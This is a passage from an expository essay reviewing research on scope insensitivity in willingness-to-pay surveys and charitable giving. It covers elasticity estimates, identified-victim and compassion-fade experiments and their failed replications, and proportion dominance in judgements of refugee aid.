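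The usual formula for elasticity divides each change by the midpoint of the two values. Between the smallest and largest spills, payment rises by NOK 783, which is 0.53 times its midpoint of NOK 1,477.5. The length of soiled coast rises by 395 kilometres, which is 1.95 times its midpoint of 202.5. The elasticity is 0.53 divided by 1.95, or 0.27.

It is tempting to read this as the exponent of a power curve, but over such a wide range that would be a mistake. With an exponent of 0.27, eighty times as much soiled coast would raise the payment to about NOK 3,500. The exponent that fits the two payments is 0.12, found by dividing the logarithm of the payment ratio (1,869/1,086) by the logarithm of the size ratio (400/5). The two figures differ because the midpoint formula can never give a change in size greater than 2, however much larger the second spill is. For small differences in size the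 methods nearly agree. For large ones the midpoint formula gives the higher figure, as it does for each of these comparisons:

| Comparison | Size multiplied by | Mean payment multiplied by | Midpoint elasticity | Power-curve exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping malls | 100 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Birds, think-aloud | 100 | 1.4 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Lofoten oil spills | 80 | 1.7 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
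| One wilderness area and all 57 | about 10 | 2.8 | 0.57 | 0.44 |

All four exponents are below 0.5, the exponent of the square-root curve, and three are far below it. A donor who followed the Lofoten curve and gave $10 for one sick child would give about $13 for eight.

A logarithmic curve also fits the Norwegian data well. Lopes and Kipperberg found that it produced almost the same four payments and fitted better than a model that estimated each spill size separately. Each doubling of the soiled coast adds about NOK 120 to the payment on that curve. Four spill sizes are too few to tell a logarithmic curve from a power curve.

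### Thirteen reasons for a weak response

Lopes and Kipperberg collected 13 explanations for weak responses to scope. Four come from standard economics. Additional units of a good may be worth less, some ordinary preferences imply very little sensitivity to scope, market goods may be a good or a poor substitute for the environment, and households may have little money to spare. Two concern the respondents, who may not know the place or may want different things from it. Five involve the survey and its analysis: poor design, misunderstanding of what is on offer, the choice of which answers to discard, statistical assumptions, and too few respondents. The last two, from behavioural economics, are the warm glow and the tendency of preferences to change depending on whether people evaluate options separately or together.

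Several of these factors mattered in Lopes and Kipperberg's own survey, and disbelief had the largest effect. The questionnaire stated that a spill would certainly happen within ten years unless the country took further precautions. When asked afterwards, respondents put the chance at 54% on average for the small spill but only 27% for the very large one. Adjusting for this disbelief gave estimated payments of NOK 1,020 for the small spill and NOK 2,394 for the very large one, and raised the midpoint elasticity from 0.27 to 0.41. Doubt that the larger spill would happen therefore explained part of the apparent indifference to its size.

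They also identified people who had given charitable reasons for voting yes, such as that their household would pay for any good environmental purpose. Allowing for this motive reduced the estimated payment by NOK 397 for the small spill and NOK 384 for the very large one. These similar reductions are consistent with people paying a fixed sum for moral satisfaction and a further sum that grew with the damage. The evidence is weak, because the estimates are imprecise and the reductions for the two middle sizes were less alike, at NOK 528 and NOK 305. Still, it suggests that Kahneman and Knetsch could be right about only part of the payment.

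The choice of statistical method affected the results as much as any of the respondents' beliefs did. A technique that makes fewer assumptions about how payments are distributed gave NOK 1,141 and NOK 1,327 for the two extremes, an elasticity of only 0.08. Lopes and Kipperberg also left a quarter of the respondents out of the main estimates because they considered those respondents' stated reasons for their votes invalid. Including them weakened the response to scope. The survey supports elasticities from 0.08 to 0.41, depending on how the analyst treats the answers.

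### How large a response is plausible

Economists have not agreed on a minimum acceptable elasticity. One group of critics has suggested 0.2 or 0.5. Whitehead (2016) simulated the elasticities that ordinary preferences would produce in *Plausible Responsiveness to Scope in Contingent Valuation*. Dugstad and colleagues report that 95% of these simulated elasticities lay between 0.63 and 1.00 under one set of assumptions, and between 0.18 and 0.97 under another. Theorists have also shown that the elasticity can be arbitrarily close to zero if the value of the good has an upper bound. But if any elasticity above zero is acceptable, a survey can hardly fail the test, so passing it means little.

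The adding-up test is stricter. It requires that what people would pay for one part of a programme, plus what they would pay for each further part once they had the earlier ones, equal what they would pay for the whole. Each further part may be worth less than the last, so diminishing value does not explain a failure. But people who pay for the good feeling they get from giving would get it again with each part, and so would offer more in total for the separate parts than for the whole. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) found only three earlier studies that made it possible to judge whether the response was large enough. They argued that another study had found too small a response, even though its scope effect was significant. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), who conducted that study, replied in *On the adequacy of scope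 test results* that the critics had misinterpreted it.

The critics then ran their own adding-up test on improvements to rivers and lakes, and the survey answers failed it (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2015, *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*). Their data were untidy, and the result depends on how yes and no votes are converted into an average. In *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates*, Whitehead tried three other standard methods, and two of them showed no significant difference between what people would pay for the whole and the sum of what they would pay for the parts. The dispute has continued, and Whitehead (2024) acknowledged a mistake in his reanalysis but maintained that correcting it did not change his conclusions.

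Data from willingness-to-pay surveys are often untidy. In *A Meta-Analysis of Single-Bound Contingent Valuation*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 120 sets of yes or no votes from 51 articles. In 22% of the comparisons between two prices, a larger share of people said yes to the higher one. On average, a widely used estimate of mean willingness to pay was 1.7 times as high as a cautious lower bound, and in one case it was 12 times as high. A single scope elasticity compares two such estimates, so it can be quite imprecise.

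Other evidence comes from choice experiments, in which people choose between packages with different features and prices. Dugstad and colleagues reviewed ten environmental articles that used these experiments. Four used a formula that gives each extra unit the same value, so they assumed a proportional response and could not test for one. Studies with more flexible formulas mostly implied elasticities below one, although a study of forests lost to climate change implied a more than proportional response. In their own experiment on renewable energy in Norway, Dugstad and colleagues found elasticities between 0.13 and 0.58. The elasticity depended on the feature, the statistical model, the region and the unit they used to describe wind power.

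Chung (2025) found elasticities at the top of that range. The survey asked people what they would pay to protect 20% or 50% of the Amazon rainforest, and the elasticity was 0.58 among those who watched a video and 0.59 among those who used virtual reality. Both groups would pay about two-thirds more to protect two and a half times as much forest.

In these surveys, willingness to pay usually rises with the size of the good, but in most cases much less than proportionally. This supports a curve that rises more and more slowly. It gives little support to a flat curve as a general rule, and even less to one that falls. No single exponent describes the response, because wording, belief in the scenario and statistical method can each change the exponent by as much as it varies between studies.

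Nearly all the payments were also hypothetical, and people tend to overstate what they would give. In an experiment on protecting river flows in Montana, more people offered money when the request was hypothetical than when they had to pay at once. But Arrow and colleagues note that those who offered money offered similar amounts in both cases. If people overstate about equally for small and large programmes, the payments are inflated but rise just as steeply with the size of the programme. The experiment couldn't test this, because everyone was asked about the same rivers.

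## Donation experiments with one victim and with many

Unlike the payment surveys, some experiments in which people give money to sick or hungry children suggest that help can fall as the number of victims grows. These experiments grew out of a distinction between known and statistical lives that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in a 1968 essay, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. A known life is that of a particular person in danger, while a statistical life is one that will be lost among many people in danger, though no one can yet tell whose it will be.

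Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. He expected strangers to flood the post office with coins for her. But if people read that without a sales tax Massachusetts hospitals would get worse and slightly more patients would die, he expected few to care.

### When someone has already chosen the victim

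Schelling's two cases differ in several ways, so they can't show which difference matters. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) discusses four differences. A known victim is more vivid. The victim's need is certain, while a statistical death is only a probability. People judge the known victim's case after the misfortune, when it is easier to blame someone, but judge a statistical death in advance. The known victim is the whole group in danger, while statistical deaths are a small fraction of a large population. The paper's experiments strongly supported only this last explanation, which would make the identifiable victim effect largely a case of proportion dominance.

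Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that this was a complete explanation. They noted that the public had sent more than $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, a child trapped in a Texas well, and that the same money spent on preventive care might have saved hundreds of children. To isolate the effect of identifying a victim, they had to single out a person without revealing anything about them, since even a name might attract sympathy.

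In one experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each received tokens worth $10, and half then drew cards that made them lose the tokens. Each student who kept the tokens could share them with one of the losers, chosen by drawing a number from a bag. Some drew the number before deciding how much to share, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned whose number it was. Those who had already drawn a number gave an average of $3.42, while those who had yet to draw one gave $2.12.

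That is a large difference (*d* ≈ 0.6). However, the experimenters assigned students to the two versions in groups of ten, so anything peculiar to one session could have affected many answers at once.

Small and Loewenstein ran a second experiment in a more realistic setting. They paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 each to complete a survey, then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. The letter described four needy families. One version said the charity had already chosen a family to get the house, without saying which, and the other said it had not yet chosen. People gave an average of $2.93 when the charity had chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

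### One sick child or eight

In both experiments the money went to a single recipient or family, so they tested the effect of identifying victims but not the effect of their number. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied both. Students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem read about either one child or eight whose lives were in danger. In either case, a new drug could save them if donors raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000). Some students learned only this, while others also learned the children's names and ages and saw a photograph. The single child was always one of the eight in the group photograph, and different students saw different children, so the single child was no more appealing on average than the group.

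In the second of their three studies, 112 students said how much they would give. Adding a name, an age and a picture raised the average offer for one child from 36.1 shekels to 52.9. For eight children, the average was lower with these details (29.9 shekels) than without them (45.4), but this difference was not statistically significant. When the effect of one factor (here, identification) depends on another (the number of children), statisticians call it an interaction. If there were no real interaction, chance would produce one at least this strong less than 1% of the time.

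The single child therefore drew larger offers than the group only when the children had names and faces. Averaged over all the versions, the number of children had no significant effect. Kogut and Ritov found the same in their first study, of 247 students, and called it "quantity neglect". That study also added the identifying details one at a time, and offers for a single child rose significantly above those for an unidentified child only when the students saw a picture.

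In the third study, Kogut and Ritov paid 78 students ten shekels each and invited them to put a donation in an unmarked envelope. Students who saw one child gave 6.37 shekels on average, and students who saw all eight gave 3.22. Those who saw one child also reported more distress, but not more sympathy.

Donors may instead have thought that a lone family needed them more, because the total was fixed and each of eight families had to raise only an eighth of it. Kogut and Ritov tested this in a companion paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005). They asked 166 students how likely the families were to get the money, and the answers hardly differed between one child and eight. They also asked 67 other students about a drug that cost 200,000 shekels for one child or 1.6 million for eight, the same cost per child. The students still offered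 more for the single child, 38.62 shekels compared with 27.85.

The effect seems to depend on the pictured person being a victim. In another experiment in the companion paper, 227 students could help gifted children attend an expensive study programme. When the children came from poor families, students offered an average of 79.58 shekels for one pictured child and 33.04 for a pictured group. When students learned nothing about the families' finances, the averages were much closer, at 26.58 and 18.70.

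When Kogut and Ritov made people choose between a single child and a group of seven others, most chose the group. But comparing the two reduced donations. Students who saw only the single child gave 9.50 shekels on average, while those who had to choose gave 7.58 and those who could divide their money as they liked gave 5.49 in total. Showing donors both cases may make them more sensitive to the number of victims without raising more money.

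### From one child to two

Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether compassion starts to fade at the second victim in *Compassion Fade*. They told 208 Swedish students about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl facing hunger, about Moussa, a nine-year-old boy in the same position, or about both. The students said how much of 70 kronor they would give. The average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the two together.

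Donations fell much less when the money was real. A further 168 students, who had just earned 70 kronor in coins, gave on average 24.5 kronor to one child and 21.5 to two. Västfjäll and colleagues called this difference significant, but it is so only on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a fall. On the usual two-tailed test, chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about one time in ten.

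In their third study, 131 students considered hypothetical gifts to one, two or eight children. Some saw separate photographs of unrelated children, while others saw the same children together in one photograph and read that they were a family. The average gift fell from 31.8 kronor for one child to 25.9 for two unrelated children and 20.0 for eight. When the children were described as siblings, the average was 32.9 kronor for two and 32.1 for eight.

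This agrees with the earlier finding that poor children attract larger donations as a family. The photograph alone probably doesn't explain it, because Kogut and Ritov also showed their eight children together and found that donations fell. But students judged the eight siblings to be needier than the eight unrelated children, and a family with eight hungry children may well seem poorer. Making the children a family also restored giving only to about its level for one child, with eight siblings receiving 0.3 kronor more, so the students still took almost no account of number.

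The fourth study was about deaths rather than donations. In it, 559 University of Oregon students chose between two plans for dealing with a train leaking toxic chemicals. Under the first plan, either 40 or 60 people would die, with equal chances. Under the second, there was a 50% chance that 150 people would die. Otherwise, depending on the version of the question, either nobody would die or one, two or three engineers would, and the students saw the engineers' names and pictures. About half the students chose the second plan when it offered a chance of no deaths, compared with 34% when one engineer was at risk, 33% with two and 40% with three.

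Västfjäll and colleagues interpret the drop as reluctance to lose an identified person, and one student wrote that "one specific death made it seem all too real". But adding the engineer also removed the chance that nobody would die, which many students had given as their reason for choosing the second plan. No group considered one unnamed death, so we can't tell from the study which change mattered. Support recovered slightly when there were three engineers, which would be the sign of fading, but the increase was not significant.

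The table gives the average donations, in shekels for Kogut and Ritov and in kronor for *Compassion Fade*. All the children had names and pictures, and the groups were not described as families.

| Experiment | Money | One child | Group | Group average as a share of the single child's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogut and Ritov, first study | Hypothetical | 83.9 | 43.5 (eight) | 52% |
| Second study | Hypothetical | 52.9 | 29.9 (eight) | 57% |
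| Third study | Real | 6.4 | 3.2 (eight) | 51% |
| Kogut and Ritov, companion paper, first experiment | Real | 10.7 | 5.0 (eight) | 47% |
| Same cost per child | Hypothetical | 38.6 | 27.9 (eight) | 72% |
| Second experiment | Real | 9.5 | 5.6 (seven) | 59% |
| *Compassion Fade*, Study 1a | Hypothetical | 37.7 | 26.3 (two) | 70% |
| Study 1b | Real | 24.5 | 21.5 (two) | 88% |
| Study 3 | Hypothetical | 31.8 | 20.0 (eight) | 63% |

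The group received less in all nine comparisons, but this is weaker evidence for a fall in donations than it looks, because seven of the nine involved fewer than 80 people. With so few people, only a large difference is statistically significant. If researchers publish only the experiments that find one, the published averages will exaggerate the effect and may even show an effect where none exists.

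### Two meta-analyses of different effects

In a meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from 22 experiments on whether people give more to identified victims than to unidentified ones. They found an average correlation of .05 between identification and helping, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.1. The effect was most reliable for a single victim, and for a photographed child in poverty who was not to blame for it.

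Butts and colleagues (2019), in *Helping one or helping many*, asked instead whether people help less as the group of victims grows. They combined 95 samples, totalling 13,259 people, and found that larger groups reduced both the intention to help and actual helping. People also expected to feel less good about helping larger groups and thought their help would achieve less. However, group size had no significant effect on empathic concern, the feeling for the victims themselves. Kogut and Ritov's student participants likewise reported no more sympathy for one child than for eight. If that is right, "compassion fade" is a misleading name, because the decline is in how good people expect to feel about giving and how much they think it achieves.

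Butts and colleagues also examined whether the effect depended on the total number of victims in the disaster and on how certain, long-lasting and severe the threat was. Their average sample had about 140 people. An experiment that splits 140 people into two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nearly half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A literature made up of samples this small is vulnerable to selective publication.

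*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* (Majumder and colleagues, 2024) reports that Maximilian Maier and colleagues checked Lee and Feeley's data for publication bias and found moderate evidence of it. After allowing for this bias, they estimated an average correlation of 0.002. The data were about 15 times as likely if identification had no effect as if it had one.

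Their method fits many statistical models and averages the estimates, giving the best-supported models the most weight. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises this approach for pulling estimates towards zero twice. Suppose the true effect is 0.20 and the data are weak. The starting assumption that small effects are more likely may reduce the estimate to 0.10, and averaging with models that fix the effect at zero may reduce it to 0.05. An average of zero can also hide real effects in opposite directions.

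The first criticism has limited force here, because the largest experiments in Lee and Feeley's collection showed almost no effect even without a correction. One experiment with 12,802 participants found a correlation of 0.004. The second criticism is harder to dismiss, because a picture of a hungry child might increase donations in some appeals while other identifying details reduce them.

Maier and colleagues' reanalysis is about identification rather than number, and one effect can occur without the other, so it does not refute Butts and colleagues. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) found mostly no effect of identification on how much people were willing to donate, although it did affect their emotions. In one experiment, a letter from parents to a child with cancer moved people more than a description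 of a hospital's work but led them to offer less money. In the paper's fifth study, however, willingness to donate fell as the number of victims grew.

### Repeating the experiment with 1,835 people

Majumder and colleagues ran a preregistered replication of Kogut and Ritov's second study. They recruited 2,003 Americans in 2019 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After exclusions, 1,835 remained, 16 times as many as in the original. They used the original photographs, slightly distorted to make the children harder to recognise, and replaced the Israeli names with common American ones. The drug now cost $500,000. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how many whole dollars they would give.

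The appeal had eight versions. Four matched the original, with one child or eight, identified or not. The other four described the identified children as American or Russian, because Kogut and Ritov had found in later work that a single victim's advantage depends on the victim belonging to the donor's own group.

In the four matching versions, Majumder and colleagues found that neither identification nor number had a significant effect on donations, distress or sympathy, and that the two did not interact. Their design could detect effects much weaker than the original interaction. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists this as the original study's only replication and records it as a failure.

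Across all eight versions, the difference in donations between one child and eight was about 0.09 standard deviations, which was not significant. Given the size of the sample, a true difference much above 0.18 is unlikely. In Kogut and Ritov's real-money study, the single child's advantage was about 0.7. Nationality had a modest effect, in that people offered less for Russian children than for American ones (*d* = 0.24) and were less distressed about them.

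### Possible reasons for the failure

Imaginary money can't explain why Majumder and colleagues got a different result, because the study they copied used it too. But people may be careless with money they don't have, and nobody has repeated Kogut and Ritov's real-money experiments on this scale. In *Compassion Fade*, the effect was smaller with real gifts than with hypothetical ones, so there is no particular reason to expect real money to restore the effect.

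The scale for donations is a more serious problem. Kogut and Ritov let people name any sum, while Majumder and colleagues capped answers at $5. The average answer in the replication was about $3, and roughly 36% of those who read about identified American children chose the maximum. Some of them might have offered more for one child than for eight without the cap. But the scale for distress did not change in this way, and the replication still found no trace of Kogut and Ritov's result that distress was highest for the single identified child. The donation scale was also sensitive enough to show the difference between American and Russian children.

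The participants were American adults with an average age of 40, whereas the original participants were Israeli students, and these differences could matter. *The elusive power of the individual victim*, which also found no advantage for one victim over many, suggests that less analytical people may respond more to a single victim, and that this might explain some of the conflicting results. Majumder and colleagues reply that Mechanical Turk samples often give the same results as representative ones, and that if the effect exists only in particular groups, it is less important than researchers have supposed. The second point seems right, because Slovic used the effect to explain why whole nations ignore genocide.

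The distorted photographs may have weakened the effect, since in Kogut and Ritov's first study only the version with a picture produced a clear advantage over an unidentified child. Majumder and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest testing it with the unaltered pictures. But if slightly blurring a photograph can remove the effect, it would be a weak basis for a theory of mass indifference.

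People may also have become used to appeals that show a single suffering child, or suspicious of them, because charities have used them heavily since 2005. Majumder and colleagues think the passage of time is an unlikely explanation, because other researchers have successfully repeated experiments from 1985 and 1997. But those experiments tested whether people overrate their own abilities and are confused about inflation, and charities had not spent the intervening years trying to exploit either tendency. This explanation remains possible, though no one has tested it directly.

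### Why no difference is still a kind of insensitivity

If people respond equally to one child and to eight, this contradicts compassion fade but is still scope insensitivity. Majumder and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a larger group ought to evoke more concern and more help. The drug costs $500,000 whether it saves one child or eight, so each dollar does eight times as much good for the larger group, which makes equal giving even odder.

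Because of the same $5 limit, the experiment is better evidence that donations don't fall as the number of children rises than that they stay flat. With an average of about $3 for one child, the collapse curve with an exponent of −0.5 predicts about $1.06 for eight, well within the limit. The square-root curve predicts about $8.50 and the proportional curve $24, both above it. If participants had wanted to give more for the larger group, more of them should still have chosen $5 and raised the average, so the result does suggest that many people ignored the number of children. But it can't show how much more they would have given without the limit.

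## The drop-in-the-bucket feeling

The donation experiments changed how many people a gift could help, while other experiments keep that number fixed and change how many other people are in danger. If every life counts the same, saving 4,500 people is worth as much in a camp of 250,000 as in a camp of 11,000. But help that solves only a fraction of a problem can feel like a drop in the bucket, and people may then see less point in giving it.

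### The same rescue in a small camp and a large one

The refugee camps come from *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996). In the summer of 1994, when more than a million people had fled Rwanda, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine being an official in a small developing country with four programmes to consider. Two would each provide enough clean water to save 4,500 refugees with cholera, one in the camp of 11,000 and the other in the camp of 250,000. The remaining two dealt with roads and unemployment at home.

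The students compared each refugee programme separately with the domestic programmes, on a scale from −6 to +6 where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The average was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one. When later asked where it was better to save lives, 44% of the students chose the small camp, 14% chose the large one and 42% had no preference.

Only one student mentioned riots, which could be a sensible reason to prefer the small camp, since a little water in a huge, desperate camp might start one. Seven mentioned contagion. This could also favor the small camp, because people who recovered in the large one might catch the disease again, but several of the seven used it to argue for the large camp.

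In a second experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a plane carrying a water purifier that could keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day. The plane would meet another 45% of a small camp's water need, or another 2% of a large camp's. On a scale from 0 to 8, students rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would send the plane to a small camp 93% of the time and to a large one 59% of the time. These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp.

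In the third experiment, 165 students played the head of a medical charity and said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher minimum for diseases that killed more people. Their median answers were 9,000 for a disease with 15,000 deaths a year, 60,000 for one with 160,000 and 100,000 for one with 290,000. Another 28% set the same minimum for every disease, and their median was only 100. The students then ranked three treatments whose results they saw side by side. Most put the one that saved the most lives first, while about 16% ranked them by the proportion saved.

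In *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated the first two experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They measured the effect of camp size with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers associated with camp size, excluding variation due to the experiment's other factors.

| Experiment | Original effect | Replications | Camp favoured in the replications |
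|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee programme against a domestic one | 0.14, favouring the small camp | 0.06, 0.21 and 0.13 | Large, all three times |
| Water-purification plane | 0.55, favouring the small camp | 0.62 and 0.24 | Small, both times |

FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* records this outcome as mixed, which understates it. Replications of the first experiment found the opposite effect in three separate samples, and in one of them the effect was larger than the original.

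Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how people compared the programmes, what they knew, and a wish to put their own country first. The wording may also matter. In the plane experiment, each scenario gave the percentage of the camp's need that the plane would meet, while the figure of 1,500 lives appeared in the introduction. In the first experiment, people learned the size of the camp, and some may have thought a camp of 250,000 had greater need. If so, proportion dominance is strong when an appeal gives a percentage, but it is not a general tendency to dismiss large disasters.

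*Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation* (Baron, 1997) offers a simpler explanation, that people confuse proportions with differences. A treatment that halves a risk of two in a million prevents one death per million people. A treatment that removes a tenth of a risk of one in a thousand prevents 100, but it sounds less effective because a tenth is less than a half. In Baron's first experiment, people would pay less for government medical insurance when more patients were incurable, even though the number who could be cured stayed the same. In the second, people would pay about the same whether he described a reduction in risk as a percentage or as a number of lives, although they knew that some of the risks were much more common than others. People could make this mistake without feeling anything about the patients who can't be helped.

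### Children whom nobody can help

*Pseudoinefficacy*, by Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga, proposes that the people a donor can't help do affect how the donor feels about giving, because thinking about them is unpleasant. Its experiments use only a few named children, so a donor could hardly see the gift as a drop in the bucket. Most of the experiments measure the warm glow people expect to feel if they give.

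In the first experiment, 94 Swedish students earned 70 kronor in coins and read a letter from a charity. Some read about one hungry child, Rokia or Moussa, while others read about both and learned that their money would go to one *or* the other. Donations averaged 26.5 kronor for the single child and 20.2 when there were two, and students who read about two also felt less good about giving. The students may not have given up real money, since the paper describes coins and an envelope but later calls the donations hypothetical. Those who read about two children may also have given less partly because they disliked not knowing which child they would help.

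To deal with that uncertainty, the second experiment showed 104 students a girl called Nayani, who would probably die without help. She appeared either alone or in colour beside six other named children, who were in faded black and white, with a note that the student could help only her. Average warm glow, on a scale from 0 to 7, was 3.3 when she was alone and 2.5 when the others were there. Compassion for Nayani fell from 4.1 to 3.2. In a third version, all seven children appeared in colour and the students could help one without knowing which, and warm glow was 2.9. Uncertainty about which child they would help can't be the whole explanation, because warm glow was lowest when the students knew they would help Nayani but could also see the other six.

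In the third experiment, 543 Americans read a reason why some children might not get aid. A boy named Ofelo was starving and needed food. The children beside him were ill from dirty water and needed medicine, and aid for them "may not be available". Participants rated their warm glow from 0 to 100 for one version, then for the other four. The last column of the table is a simple prediction, explained below.

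| Children helped / not helped | First rating, separate groups | All ratings, same people | Averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 54.9 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| 1 / 1 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| 1 / 6 | 47.1 | 45.4 | 46.7 |
| 2 / 0 | 55.8 | 53.7 | 53.6 |
| 2 / 1 | 60.4 | 51.4 | 50.9 |

Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga call the drops in the first column, from 54.9 to 50.8 and 47.1, statistically significant, but their own averages and standard deviations don't support that. On an ordinary test, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the drop to 50.8 about one time in three, and one as large as the drop to 47.1 about one time in fifteen. The evidence is much stronger when the same people rate every version, but those people could see what the researchers were varying.

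In the fourth experiment, students at the University of Oregon rated four cases in a fixed order. In the first three, they could help six children, then two, then one, but one other child always went without help. In the last, they could help a single child and no one was left out. Both the 143 students in a classroom and the 48 in a laboratory expected the most warm glow from the last case, even more than from helping six children out of seven. The fixed order is a weakness, because the last case may have come as a relief after three in which a child was left out.

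The fifth experiment tested whether the extra pictures were just a distraction. Among 148 students, showing the child with six other children lowered warm glow, but showing the child with six plain shapes did not. In a companion experiment with 104 students, six unpleasant pictures unrelated to the appeal, such as one of a shark, also lowered it. Students who felt worse about the unhelped children, or about the unpleasant pictures, expected less warm glow from helping.

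### How the bad feeling might spread

These results suggest that people mix two feelings. They feel good about the child they can help and bad about something else on the page, and the bad feeling lowers the rating they give to helping. The paper compares this with an experiment on dinnerware, in which people offered less for a set of plates when it came with extra pieces, some intact and some broken. They seemed to average the values of the pieces when they should have added them.

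Averaging fits the ratings for Ofelo well. Suppose each helped child counts for 53.6 points and each unhelped child for 45.6, and warm glow is the average over everyone in the picture. Those two values come from the first two rows of the table, and the average then comes within 1.3 points of the ratings in the other three. If each unhelped child instead subtracted four points, six of them would have brought the rating down to about 30. Averaging also predicts that helping two children feels no better than helping one, as people reported. It fits the Oregon students less well. It predicts only a slight preference for helping the single child over helping six out of seven, but their preference was large.

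People who feel less warm glow don't necessarily give less. *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga 2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports two donation experiments that the published article omits. In the first, 662 students saw one child they could help and six they could not. About 31% said the six put them off helping, and they offered an average of $9.45 out of an imaginary $25. The 29% who said the six made them want to help more offered an average of $14.24. But every student saw the six children, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them raised or lowered donations overall.

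The second experiment did have a comparison group. For some of the 353 participants, other donors had already helped the six children. The researchers promised to donate the amounts given in some of the answers, drawn at random, so the charity would receive real money but participants paid nothing. People who said the unhelped children discouraged them gave much more when other donors had already helped the six. Overall, donations did not differ significantly between the two versions. The unhelped children apparently discouraged some people and spurred others to give, so pseudo-inefficacy may describe one kind of donor better than donors in general. It is also a little circular to sort people by whether they felt discouraged and then find that the discouraged ones gave less.

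### Believing that help will work

If people hold back because their help seems useless, they should respond more to a large group once they believe they can do some good. The psychologists Daniel Lim and David DeSteno tested this with appeals about the war in Darfur that pictured either one child or eight. *How Life Adversity Can Make Us Resistant to Psychic Numbing* (Quist, 2019) reports that people who had lived through little adversity felt the same compassion for eight children as for one, while people who had suffered severe adversity felt more for the eight. Those who had suffered severe adversity also believed more strongly that they could help, and this belief predicted how much compassion they felt for the eight children.

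Lim and DeSteno then tried to create the belief. They gave participants an empathy test, said that empathetic people are good at relieving others' pain, and falsely told half the participants that they had scored high. Among those who had experienced little adversity, the false score raised compassion for the eight children to the level felt by those who had suffered most.

DeSteno's explanation, in Northeastern University's *Here's the secret to unlocking our compassion*, is that people who feel unable to ease mass suffering try not to feel anything about it. The experiments fit this, but they don't show that a sense of efficacy keeps compassion from falling, because compassion was flat without it. They also measured only what people felt, and not what they gave. People who have just been told they are unusually empathetic have another reason to report a lot of compassion, because they may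 want to live up to the description. Volunteering might be a more honest way to build the same belief. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Lim and DeSteno suggest work in disaster relief or with the dying.

Ein-Gar and Give'on (2022), in *The Influence of Proportion Dominance and Global Need Perception on Donations*, looked for a drop-in-the-bucket effect among causes instead of victims. They had 207 students imagine joining a charity app and choose either four or eight causes they cared about. The students then said how much of a possible 50-shekel prize they would give to a campaign that matched their preferences. Those who chose four causes offered 26.56 shekels on average, and those who chose eight offered 21.52. In a second study, with 501 adults, those who had to choose five causes offered $9.35 out of $20, and those who had to choose ten offered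 $8.00.

Ein-Gar and Give'on argue that helping one cause out of four feels more meaningful than helping one out of eight. But they did not ask people how meaningful it felt, and there is a simpler explanation. A campaign that matches one of a donor's four favourite causes probably matters a lot to them, while one that matches their eighth choice may not. The relationship reversed when people could choose as many causes as they liked, up to a limit. Among 480 users of a real donation website, those who chose more causes were more likely to select a campaign to support, although they did not give significantly more money. Being aware of many other needs evidently doesn't always put people off.

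### When an action really is futile

People who think their help is futile are sometimes right. If the water purifier breaks down on arrival, the plane saves nobody. This is *real inefficacy*, and it is a good reason for a donor to send the money somewhere else. If the purifier works, it saves 1,500 people, which is a *real but small contribution* in a camp where many thousands still have no clean water. *Pseudo-inefficacy* would be keeping the plane at home because of the thousands it can't help.

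Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga illustrate the mistake with a version of the philosopher Peter Singer's story about a child drowning in a shallow pond. In their version, a passer-by can save the child but sees a second one drowning too far away to save. Few people would think this a reason not to save the first child.

The three are easy to confuse because a small share can be a sign of real inefficacy. Half a flood wall may keep out no water, and a food convoy that meets 2% of a city's need might never get through the crowd. In such cases the share matters because it affects how many people the action saves. Once we know how many that is, the share no longer matters. We still need to know whether the same money or time could save more people elsewhere, but we can't learn that from the size of the unmet need.

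Suppose $50,000 worth of medicine would save ten lives. In a crisis that threatens 100 people, it cuts the deaths to 90, and in one that threatens a million, it cuts them to 999,990. Both rescues save ten people at $5,000 each, but a person who judges by proportion compares 10% with 0.001% and values the first ten thousand times as highly. If felt loss grows with the square root of the number of deaths, the first rescue reduces it by 0.51 units and the second by 0.005, which is still a hundredfold difference. Yet the larger crisis may be the better place to give, because with a million people in danger it should be easier to find ten whom the medicine can save cheaply.

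### One chance in a billion

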